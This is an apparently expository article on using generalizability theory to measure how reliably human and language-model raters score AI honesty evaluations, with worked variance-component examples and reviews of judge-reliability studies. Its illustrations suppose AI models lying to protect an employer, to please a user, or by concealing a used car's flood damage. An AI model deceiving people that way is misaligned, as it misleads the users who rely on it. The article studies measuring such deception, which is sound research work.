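Suppose that several models answer the same items in the same set of wordings. Each model gives several samples per prompt, and every rater scores every response. Let m, i, w, r and s stand for model, item, wording, rater and sample. One rater's score for one response is then

X = μ + m + i + w + r + mi + mw + mr + iw + ir + wr + miw + mir + mwr + iwr + miwr + s(miw) + e

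μ is the average of all scores, and each letter or group of letters is a deviation from what the simpler terms predict. The brackets in s(miw) mean that each sample belongs to only one combination of model, item and wording. The last term, e, is the residual. The deviations average zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of 17 variance components, one for each term after μ.

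| Component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models are more honest than others on average |
| Item | Some scenarios lead to more dishonesty in every model |
| Wording | One style of question leads to more dishonesty in every model |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others with every response |
| Model × item | Models differ in which scenarios they lie in |
| Model × wording | A style of question makes some models less honest but not others |
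| Model × rater | Some raters are especially strict or lenient with particular models |
| Item × wording | Rewording matters in some scenarios and not in others |
| Item × rater | Raters differ in what they count as a lie in particular scenarios |
| Wording × rater | Some raters mark replies to one style of question more strictly |
| Sample | A model answers the identical prompt honestly once and dishonestly another time |
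| Residual | A rater judges one particular response unusually strictly or leniently, or makes a slip |

The model × item component includes variance from models that lie only under one kind of pressure. Suppose one model lies to protect an employer but never to please a user, and another does the reverse. Each behaves predictably, and they could have the same average score on a test with equal numbers of both scenarios. On a test made up mostly of employer scenarios, the second model would look far more honest. If the claim is about honesty across both kinds of pressure, this difference is an error caused by the choice of items.

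The five remaining components are interactions among three or four factors and describe narrower exceptions. A model that conceals the used car's flood damage only when the customer asks casually would contribute to model × item × wording. If one rater regards that model's hints about the car as lies but accepts similar hints from other models and in other scenarios, the difference contributes to model × item × rater.

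### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. Models and items are crossed, written m × i, when every model answers every item. A facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Samples are always nested, because a response from one model to one prompt cannot also come from a second model. A colon marks nesting, so r:m means each model has its own raters.

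In a nested design, each model has its own raters, so a low score could come from a dishonest model or a strict rater. The design merges a rater's general strictness with any special strictness towards the model being scored, and both add to the error in comparing models. A crossed design separates these two components because the same raters score every model. Their general strictness then lowers all the scores equally and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

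Nesting raters in items, so that each item has its own raters, can increase reliability. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan describes an invented writing test in which each student answers three essay questions and each answer gets two ratings. The reliability for ranking students is 0.74 if the same two raters mark all three questions and 0.76 if each question has its own pair, because the second design averages over six raters instead of two. But data from the nested design can't separate differences in raters' general strictness from their disagreements about particular questions. Brennan therefore recommends a fully crossed initial study, in which every rater marks every student's answer to every question, because its variance components can be used to predict the results of both crossed and nested designs.

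Wordings can be crossed with items or nested in them. They are crossed if researchers write every item in the same three styles, such as formal, casual and blunt, and nested if they write separate paraphrases for each item. A peculiarity of a shared style affects every item and so remains in the average, whereas the peculiarities of separate paraphrases partly cancel out.

### These items, or items like them

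A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set that the claim is about, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions used. Raters are a random facet if other people with the same training could have done the work. A language-model judge is a fixed facet if the same version will produce every future result. Liu and colleagues' English and Chinese prompts would be a fixed facet for a claim about those two languages, but a very small random sample for a claim about languages in general.

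*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, makes this distinction for items. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Both usually have about the same estimate, the average score, but their uncertainty differs.

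The same distinction applies to lie rates. Suppose a model never lies on 60 of a benchmark's 100 items and lies 75% of the time on the other 40, so its overall lie rate is 30%. Ignoring rater error, one sample per item gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for the model's lie rate on these 100 items. The standard error for its lie rate on all items of this type is 4.6 points, because another set of 100 might contain more or fewer items on which the model sometimes lies. Drawing ten samples per item reduces the two standard errors to 0.9 and 3.8 points. More samples can bring the first close to zero but can't reduce the second below 3.7 points.

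The simplest standard error is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. With one sample per item, it is 4.6 points here. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, describes this method as valid for generalized accuracy but says it overestimates the error for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An honesty study could therefore show that one model lied less on the study's scenarios without showing that it would lie less on other scenarios of the same kind.

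Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the AI models from error variance to universe-score variance. If the items are fixed, for example, a model's lying in just one kind of scenario counts as a real difference in its average score on those items. This raises the reliability coefficient without changing the scores, but the claim now covers only those items. At least one facet must remain random, because if all were fixed, every error would be zero by definition.

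### Estimating the components from mean squares

A study that estimates the components is called a G-study. In the simplest design, several models answer the same items and each response gets one score. The example below uses invented scores from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (fully honest) and is far too small for a real study.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
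| Model A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The calculation starts with three mean squares. Each is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently.

- For models, the means deviate from the overall mean by 1, 0 and −1. The squares add up to 2, each mean covers four items, and there are two degrees of freedom, so MS(m) = 4 × 2/2 = 4.
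- For items, the deviations are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Each mean covers three models and there are three degrees of freedom, so MS(i) = 3 × 2/3 = 2.
- The remaining deviations are what the model and item means fail to predict. Model A's mean is one point above average and item 2 is of average difficulty, so the predicted score is 3, but the actual score is 4. Four cells differ from their predictions by one point and the other eight match exactly. With (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, MS(mi) = 4/6 = 0.67.

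MS(m) can't serve as the model variance directly, because the models' averages would differ somewhat even if all the models were equally honest. An average over n items varies between models by the model variance plus 1/n of the remaining variance. Multiplying by n gives the expected value of MS(m), which is n times the model variance plus the remaining variance. The same reasoning applies to items. Setting each mean square equal to its expected value gives

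- remaining variance = MS(mi) = 0.67
- model variance = [MS(m) − MS(mi)] / number of items = (4 − 0.67)/4 = 0.83
- item variance = [MS(i) − MS(mi)] / number of models = (2 − 0.67)/3 = 0.44

The subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a true variance cannot be negative, if the models' averages differ by less than expected from the remaining variance alone. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, attributes negative estimates to sampling variability and notes that researchers often set them to zero. A larger study may resolve the problem.

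### Why one sample per cell is not enough

The remaining variance of 0.67 is ambiguous. Models A and B score 4 and 1 on item 2, but 2 and 3 on item 3. The models may respond to different pressures, or each may have given an uncharacteristic reply.

One sample per prompt cannot separate model × item interaction from sampling noise, as two extreme cases show. In the first, every model has a 50% chance of lying each time it answers any item. In the second, each model always lies on its own randomly chosen half of the items and never on the rest. If a lie is scored 1 and an honest answer 0, the variance is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all sampling noise in the first and all model × item interaction in the second. With one sample per prompt, both cases produce the same kind of table of scattered lies. A second sample would match the original half the time in the first case and every time in the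 second.

Separating sampling noise from the system-by-item interaction helps in deciding what to collect next. More samples per item average out the noise, but only more items average out the interaction, which arises when particular items consistently tempt particular systems to be dishonest. Researchers can leave the two sources mixed if they only need to predict the reliability of other tests with one sample per item, because both variances are divided by the number of items. They need to separate them if they treat the items as fixed, because the interaction then belongs to the universe score while the sampling noise is still error.

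Tasks with the same average score can have quite different mixtures of variance between questions and variance within each question. According to NIST, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark: "Penguins in a Table", which asks about simple tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether logical statements are valid. Performance varied more between questions on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies", but was more consistent on each question.

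Separating sampling noise, the model × item interaction and rater disagreement requires at least two samples per prompt and two raters per sample, for at least part of the data. Adding a second rater is not enough on its own. If both raters read the same response, their scores share its sampling noise, which stays mixed with the model × item interaction, and if each rater reads a different sample, the noise is mixed with their disagreement instead.

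A study with only one condition of a facet cannot estimate that facet's variance, which then merges with other components. NCME uses Brennan's name for this, "the problem of one." For example, if a study asks every question in one style, any advantage that style gives a particular model looks like a general difference in honesty.

### REML and models for lie labels

Solving for mean squares works well when every model answers every item and no scores are missing. For less regular data, researchers usually fit a mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). It searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the overall mean also being estimated. Without this allowance the variances would tend to come out too small, which is also why a sample variance is divided by n − 1 instead of n. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,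 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses REML, through the R package function lmer, to separate variance from items, prompt variants and repeated runs.

The additive model assumes that an effect changes the score by the same amount wherever it occurs. For labels of "lie" or "no lie" this is often unrealistic, because a lie rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A logistic mixed model adds up the effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a lie divided by the probability of no lie:

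log[P(lie) / P(no lie)] = μ + m + i + w + r + mi + …

Suppose a stressful scenario adds 1 to the log-odds of lying for every model. A model that would otherwise lie 50% of the time now lies 73% of the time, and a model that would lie 1% of the time now lies 2.7% of the time. An analysis of the raw rates would show a model × item interaction, since the scenario adds 23 percentage points for one model and less than 2 for the other. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale. The variance components from the two analyses are in different units, so a study needs to report which scale it used.

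A linear model of the 0–1 labels can still be useful because its variance components directly describe the reliability of the average score. NCME fits one to 36 people's answers to 30 right-or-wrong questions. Stanford AIMS Lab calls reliability on the log-odds scale idealized when it leaves out the randomness of individual yes-or-no outcomes, because no study observes log-odds directly. For honesty labels, the logistic model also needs a term for each response. Without one, it would treat two raters' labels of the same response as independent evidence about the AI system.

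NIST's publication uses the same family of models for right-or-wrong answers from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach. Its models group repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and use data from other groups to inform the estimates for each one. The paper recommends this approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and warns that averaging the repeats beforehand discards the variance between them. With so little data, though, the estimates can depend heavily on the prior assumptions.

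For graded rubrics, the equivalent is an ordered-threshold model, also called a cumulative link model. It assumes that each response has an underlying level of honesty, η, on a continuous scale that the rubric divides at a series of thresholds. The log-odds of a score of at least k are η − τ(k), where τ(k) is the threshold for that score. Thresholds can vary by rater, so the model can represent a rater who is strict only about the top mark, which a single severity effect can't. For example, if η is 1, a rater whose threshold for the top mark is 0.5 awards it 62% of the time, and one whose threshold is 1.5 awards it 38% of the time.

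*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which examines AI-written explanations as decision aids, fits a logistic mixed model to whether judgments were correct and an ordered-threshold model to confidence ratings from 1 to 5. Treating ratings as ordinary numbers is simpler, and Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible when there are five or more roughly evenly spaced categories.

### From components to Eρ² and Φ

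A D-study uses the estimated variance components to predict the reliability of a planned evaluation. It divides each component by the number of conditions over which the score is averaged. For example, it divides rater variance by the number of raters, and item × rater variance by the number of items times the number of raters.

Which components then count as error depends on the claim. When every model faces the same items, wordings and raters, an unusually hard set of items or a strict pair of raters lowers all the models' scores alike, and their ranking does not change. Relative error therefore contains only the components that affect models differently. For a claim about the level of a score, such as that a model averages at least 3 out of 4, the shared shifts matter too. Absolute error contains both. The generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) and the dependability coefficient (Φ) are

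Eρ² = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + relative error variance)

Φ = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + absolute error variance)

Φ is never higher than Eρ². In the small table of three models and four items, relative error is 0.67/4 = 0.167, so Eρ² = 0.833/(0.833 + 0.167) = 0.83. Absolute error adds 0.44/4 = 0.111 for the items, so Φ is 0.75.

A fuller invented example uses the same 0–4 rubric. A G-study with several wordings, samples and raters produced the variance components in the second column below, which add up to 1.00. Components not in the table are zero. The planned evaluation has 50 items, one style of wording, one sample per prompt and two raters who both score every response. All facets are random.

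| Component | Variance of one score | Divided by | Variance of the average | Counts as error for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1000 | neither |
| Item | 0.20 | 50 | 0.0040 | level |
| Wording | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | level |
| Rater | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0250 | level |
| Model × item | 0.15 | 50 | 0.0030 | ranking and level |
| Model × wording | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0300 | ranking and level |
| Model × rater | 0.02 | 2 | 0.0100 | ranking and level |
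| Item × rater | 0.06 | 100 | 0.0006 | level |
| Sample | 0.20 | 50 | 0.0040 | ranking and level |
| Residual | 0.18 | 100 | 0.0018 | ranking and level |

Sampling noise affects the ranking because each model produces its own samples, so one model's bad luck is not shared by the others. Relative error is

0.0030 + 0.0300 + 0.0100 + 0.0040 + 0.0018 = 0.0488

and Eρ² = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.0488) = 0.67. The shared shifts add

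0.0040 + 0.0100 + 0.0250 + 0.0006 = 0.0396

which brings absolute error to 0.0884, and Φ = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.0884) = 0.53.

An Eρ² of 0.67 means that if researchers repeated the whole evaluation with 50 new items, a new style of wording, new samples and two new raters, the models' scores in the two runs would correlate at about 0.67 on average. The standard error of one model's score is 0.30 points, the square root of the absolute error variance. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of only 0.32 points, so the likely error in a score is almost as large as a typical difference between a model and the average.

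Model × wording accounts for more than 60% of the relative error, even though it was one of the smallest components of a single score. Its variance stays at 0.03 because the evaluation uses only one style of wording, while averaging over 50 items reduces the much larger sampling noise from 0.20 to 0.004.

If the G-study had also used only one style of wording, its results would not have revealed this error. The estimated model variance would have been about 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, giving an Eρ² of 0.13/0.1488 = 0.87. That figure is correct for the narrower claim that some models are more honest than others when asked in this style, but the correct figure for honesty across styles is still 0.67.

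### What the inter-rater ICC concealed

In the same example, the inter-rater ICC for a single response counts every difference between responses as signal, whatever caused it:

0.10 (model) + 0.20 (item) + 0.01 (wording) + 0.15 (model × item) + 0.03 (model × wording) + 0.20 (sample) = 0.69

The four components that involve raters add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.31. The total variance is 1.00, so the ICC is 0.69. This is close to the Eρ² of 0.67, but only 0.10 of the 0.69 comes from differences between models. The other 0.59 shows that raters can recognise the results of a tempting scenario or an unlucky sample.

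If the model variance and the model × wording variance were swapped, making them 0.03 and 0.10 respectively, the raters would agree exactly as well as before and the ICC would still be 0.69. But relative error would be 0.1188, and Eρ² would fall to 0.03/0.1488 = 0.20. The ranking of models would depend mostly on which style of question the researchers had chosen.

The ICC also treats all rater error alike. The residual is the largest part of that error in a single score, at 0.18, but averaging over 50 items and two raters almost eliminates it. General strictness is smaller, at 0.05, but adding items does not reduce it. If 0.10 of the residual were strictness instead, the ICC would stay at 0.69 while Φ fell from 0.53 to 0.42. A residual five times as large would lower the ICC to 0.40 but Eρ² only to 0.64. A ranking can therefore remain almost as reliable when the ICC falls, provided that the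 raters' disagreements are scattered across many items.

The two kinds of reliability can differ widely in real data. Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying rocks and testing lake water, and three raters scored each on a scale from 0 to 4. The variance between students was 0.298, but the student × task variance was 0.493, because students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Student × rater variance was zero and the residual was 0.148. Two raters' scores on the same task would therefore correlate at (0.298 + 0.493)/0.939 = 0.84. As a measure of a student's ability across such tasks, one rater's score on one task has a reliability of only 0.298/0.939 = 0.32.

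Student × task variance raises agreement between raters but lowers the reliability of conclusions about students. Model × item variance has the same effects in an honesty test. Adding scenarios that lead different models to lie can make raters agree more, because lies are easier to tell apart from honest answers. But it can also make the average over a given number of items a less reliable guide to which model is more honest.

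## What have variance studies of AI evaluations found?

No published study appears to have divided the variance in human ratings of AI honesty among models, items, wordings, samples and raters. The closest evidence on human raters comes from ratings of teaching tasks and of interpretations of interviews. There are larger variance studies of language models as judges, but people and language models make different mistakes, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

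### How much do human raters differ in strictness?

Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked 221 teachers and other education practitioners to rate the tasks in *L2-Bench*, a new test of how well AI systems can plan and support English lessons. The practitioners scored how authentic each task was and how adequate its marking criteria were, both from 1 to 5. They gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, about three per task. None of these ratings assessed answers from AI systems.

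Differences in severity between raters made up 27% of the variance for authenticity and 33% for adequacy. On both scales, rater severity had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Two practitioners picked at random would therefore differ by about 0.45 points on average, not counting any disagreement about a particular task.

Edgell and colleagues interpret the remaining 67–73% as evidence that practitioners recognise the same underlying quality but use the scale differently. Their analysis can't show this, because their model contains only an overall average, a term for each rater and a residual. The model has no term for the task, so the residual combines real differences between tasks with disagreements about particular tasks and rating mistakes. Raters who scattered their scores at random around a personal average could produce the same percentages.

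Two raters' scores for the same task would correlate at 0.73 if the whole residual for authenticity came from real differences between tasks, and at zero if it were all error. The top of that range is unlikely because Krippendorff's α did not show strong agreement on these scales. A task term would have separated task differences from error, since 60% of the tasks had at least three raters. The severity figure is also uncertain because the study allocated tasks partly by expertise, so a practitioner with a low average may have been strict or may have received weaker tasks.

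Some practitioners also marked answers as pass or fail on individual criteria. They agreed on 89.8% of these verdicts, but α was only 0.362. Gaps like this appear when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, come closer to an honesty test because people rated text written by AI systems. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker was trying to express in interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained evaluators scored 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5, with three evaluators per sentence. The ICC for a single rating was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three ratings, it was 0.78 for accuracy and 0.74 for the other two.

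These coefficients describe individual sentences. The evaluators saw only one model's sentence for each excerpt, 12 per model, so a model with easier excerpts could look better than the others. Han and colleagues also used a form of the ICC that ignores differences in evaluators' severity, which suits designs in which the same people score everything. Here the trio of evaluators changed from sentence to sentence, so a strict trio could lower one sentence's average but not another's. The coefficients may therefore overstate how reliable the averages are.

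### Removing severity with a many-facet Rasch model

A variance component shows how much raters differ in general. To adjust the scores themselves, researchers need an estimate of each rater's severity, which a many-facet Rasch model provides. For two neighbouring scores on a rubric, k − 1 and k, the model is

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − γ − τ(k)

In an honesty study, θ would be the honesty of the response, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, γ the rater's severity, and τ(k) the threshold for moving up to score k. All four are on the same log-odds scale.

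In an invented example with two labels, "honest" and "lie", δ and τ are zero and a response has θ = 1. A lenient rater with γ = −0.5 calls it honest 82% of the time, and a strict rater with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. If the two raters had labelled different AI systems, the strict rater's system would look less honest in the raw percentages. The Rasch model attributes this gap to the raters and gives both systems the same θ.

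It can do this only if the raters' work overlaps, directly or through other raters, so it does not work when each AI system has its own raters.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) notes that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) have used a many-facet Rasch model to correct human labels in AI pipelines. Sunkavalli applied the same kind of model to language-model judges that grade essays. One of the results tests an assumption behind the correction, which is that each rater is equally severe whatever they are scoring, as in the basic formula. Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one trained rater's score and measured the judges against another trained rater, so that errors in the grouping would not distort the comparison.

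On two of four essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. Adjusting all of a judge's scores by the same amount would therefore correct some essays too much and others too little. A human rater who is strict only about evasive replies would cause the same problem in an honesty evaluation.

The model can also show whether a graded rubric works as a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey. On the question about violence, the language models agreed well (α = 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order. When neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the score between them is not the most likely one at any level of the trait being measured. In a rubric that runs from "lie" through "evasive" to "honest",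 this would suggest that "evasive" does not work as a middle grade.

A Rasch correction adjusts only for differences in severity between raters. The severity estimates will not show an error that every rater makes, such as mistaking a misleading hint for an honest answer.

### What happens when language models do the judging?

Sunkavalli's audit, which set out its hypotheses before data collection, gives the clearest variance decomposition for a single score. Twelve language models each graded 977 Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The object of measurement was the essay, which corresponds to a response in an honesty study.

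| Source of variance | Share for one score | Counterpart in an honesty study |
|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt | 3.5% | Item |
| Essay | 56.7% | Responses to the same item |
| Judge | 16.7% | General severity of a rater |
| Judge × prompt | 1.0% | Severity towards a particular item |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% | Severity towards a particular response |
| Repeat scoring | 7.8% | The same rater scoring the same response again |

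These components imply a correlation of about 0.91 between two scores by the same judge and about 0.72 between scores by two different judges. The judges' scores correlated with the human reference scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, although errors in the human scores also lower those figures. A judge can therefore score very consistently and still rank the essays rather differently from people.

The judges differed widely in severity. On average, one scored essays 30 points above the human reference and another 189 points below, a 219-point gap that the correlations do not reflect. Severity also changed with model updates. Scores fell by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5, so a study that treats its judge as a fixed facet must also fix the model version.

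On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. The judges' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. People differed much more in L2-Bench, perhaps because its practitioners came from 45 countries and had only short calibration materials. These comparisons assume that the same two people scored each English set throughout. If a larger pool shared the work, individual differences would have averaged out.

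In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing asks how precise an average score is when language models do the scoring. The main example uses 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four AI systems answered them, giving 141 responses, excluding three refusals. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe, using five versions of the judging instructions and repeating each judgment eight times.

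| Source of variance | Share for the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% |
| Repeat scoring | under 0.5% |

Judges account for the largest share of the variance partly because the calculation averages scores, dividing item variance by 141 but judge variance by no more than three. For a single score, the variance between items within a category was at least 20 times the variance between judges. Averaging also raises the judge's share in Sunkavalli's data, from 16.7% of the variance of one essay score to about 96% of the variance of one judge's average over all 977 essays. The percentages in the two tables are therefore not comparable.

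Across the safety data and a second application on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than Messing's. The larger standard errors apply to claims about what other, similar judges would find. If a claim covers only the three judges in the study, differences between them are not error, and Messing acknowledges that the wider intervals are too cautious.

More data can make the usual 95% intervals less trustworthy. Messing also had language models score matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, to estimate the average result across three judges and five versions of the instructions. A 95% interval from a single judge and version contained that average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's own average.

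For honesty research, the main limitation of the safety study is that the 43.8% figure describes uncertainty about the overall rate of safe responses, not about the ranking of the four AI systems. Each item is a prompt together with one system's response, so differences between the systems are part of the item variance. Messing notes that the statistical model leaves out the interaction between the judge and the system under test, which is the part of judge error that would affect a ranking.

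*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) has an object of measurement that extends beyond one text. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese, and two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts. The human scores were more reliable overall, but the models were reasonably consistent under some conditions, particularly on the stories. Combining human and model scores improved reliability.

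Each student completed four tasks, so Song and colleagues could treat tasks as a random facet and count a student's uneven performance across them as error. An inter-rater coefficient from a single task would include that variation in the real differences between students, so it can look high when the prompt is fixed.

Language models can also agree because they share a mistake. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of expert observers. Hardy and Kim then calculated the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and divided the variance in these squared differences among lessons, aspects, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained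 only 15% of this variance.

That share probably underestimates how much these choices matter. Hardy and Kim compared every model's rating of a lesson with the same learning figure, so any noise in that figure looks like an error that all the models share. This noise does not affect the high correlations between models, which suggest that a panel of judges can have a high reliability coefficient and still make the same errors.

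### How much does the prompt matter?

The safety study's figure of under 0.5% for prompt wording refers to the wording of the judges' instructions. The responses were already fixed, so the figure doesn't measure how rewording a question changes an AI system's answer.

Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key rather than a judge, varies the wording of the question. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt-related terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to reply with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The amount of variance attributed to wording therefore depends heavily on which prompts researchers accept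 as rewordings.

Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real?* that adding worked examples to a prompt can reverse a ranking. They tested 15 small open models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, using four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 percentage points below Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples, but 16.6 points above it with two. Averaging the two settings would give Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hide the reversal.

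Such reversals occurred in 16 of 270 comparisons across four benchmarks, but 15 of the 16 involved Llama-3.2-3B. On the science questions, its accuracy fell from 88.5% without examples to 67.7% with them. The drop disappeared when the examples were given as earlier conversation turns instead of as text before the question. Most of the reversals therefore come from one model's poor performance with one prompt format and are weak evidence that rankings are generally unstable.

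Ordinary rewording had a much smaller effect. When Li and Ni wrote four new wordings of the science prompts, only one of 93 established rankings reversed. They treat wording as a random facet to average over and the number of examples as a fixed facet, with a separate result for each setting. Honesty studies could also treat pressure as a fixed facet, because an average over relaxed and high-pressure prompts can conceal which system lies under high pressure.

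The software around an AI agent can affect its score, much as a prompt can. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, for 17 models run in six harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions). Some models did better in one harness and others in another, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's uncertainty intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for differences between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

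### Which patterns should apply to honesty ratings?

Differences in rater severity are the most likely finding to carry over to honesty and calibration evaluations, because they appear among both human and language-model raters and in several kinds of task. Their size should depend on rater training and on how much the rubric leaves open. If the rubric does not say whether a misleading implication is a lie, the differences will probably be closer in size to those among the L2-Bench practitioners than to those among trained essay markers.

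In an honesty test, raters will probably also disagree mostly about a small share of responses, most likely the evasive and misleading ones. In the safety study, judges rated 94% of responses safe, and most of the variance came from the other 6%, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

The small share of variance due to repetition is less likely to transfer to honesty studies. In the essay and safety studies, it measures how consistently a judge scores the same text. An honesty study also has to account for the AI system producing a different text next time, and this variation made a large difference to GPT-4o's results on MASK.

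The findings on wording come mainly from questions with a correct answer, which a system has no particular reason to conceal. In honesty tests, a casual or suspicious tone might affect whether the system lies, because tone can indicate whether a lie would work. Wording could still have only a small effect in these tests, but the multiple-choice results do not show that.

People and language models seem to find different responses hard to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. They measured difficulty by how far the ratings were from the Rasch models' predictions, and counted cases above each group's median as hard. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of difficulty for each summary and criterion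 correlated at only 0.15.

The largest gap between language models and people was in consistency, which is whether a summary agrees with its source. 75% of these cases were hard for the language models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Restricting the comparison to expert raters and larger language models raised agreement on quality considerably, but agreement on difficulty stayed close to zero. Checking a sales assistant's reply against a car's service file is a consistency judgment, so a language model's errors on that task may be a poor guide to where people would go wrong.

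Han and colleagues found that their language-model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked down interpretations that went beyond a speaker's literal words, even when people thought the inference was right. Such a judge could miss a lie told by implication, such as saying that a car passed its latest inspection without mentioning its flood damage.

No study has yet measured the model × rater interaction in human honesty ratings, although it is the part of rater error that matters most for ranking AI systems. For example, some raters may be especially lenient towards a system that apologises or hedges, and others towards one that sounds confident.

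## When does a variance decomposition mislead?

A reliability coefficient is a ratio, so its value depends on how much the models differ as well as on the error in their scores. The evaluation with an Eρ² of 0.67 had a model variance of 0.10 and a relative error variance of 0.0488. Suppose researchers use the same design to test more similar models, with a model variance of 0.02 and the same error variance. Eρ² falls to 0.02/0.0688 = 0.29, although the scores are just as precise. κ falls for the same reason when lies are rare.

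### A perfect scorer with a reliability of 0.52

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built a test with known correct scores from 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu replaced about two thirds of the missing claims with sentences on the same subject that asserted something else, so a judge could not rely on length or topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which claims each answer contained. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong.

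Zhu calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no scores. For a checklist of K claims,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − (sum of the variances of the single claims) / (variance of the total scores)]

KR-20 is zero when the claims are uncorrelated across responses, because the variance of the total scores then equals the sum of the variances of the individual claims. It rises towards 1 when some responses contain most of the claims and others contain few, which spreads out the totals. In generalizability theory, KR-20 is the Eρ² of a design with responses as the object of measurement and claims as the only facet, so it has no term for the judge.

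KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that never made a mistake would have had about the same figure, so 0.52 doesn't show that this judge's reliability was mediocre. The close match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors tended to fall in the same answers and questions, and this clustering pushed the coefficient back up.

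A simulation varied the answers and the judge separately. Each simulated answer had its own probability of containing any given claim, which Zhu drew from a range centred on 50%. The table gives the average KR-20 for four of the ranges:

| Range of probabilities | No judge errors | 4.7% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 30–70% | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
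| 20–80% | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
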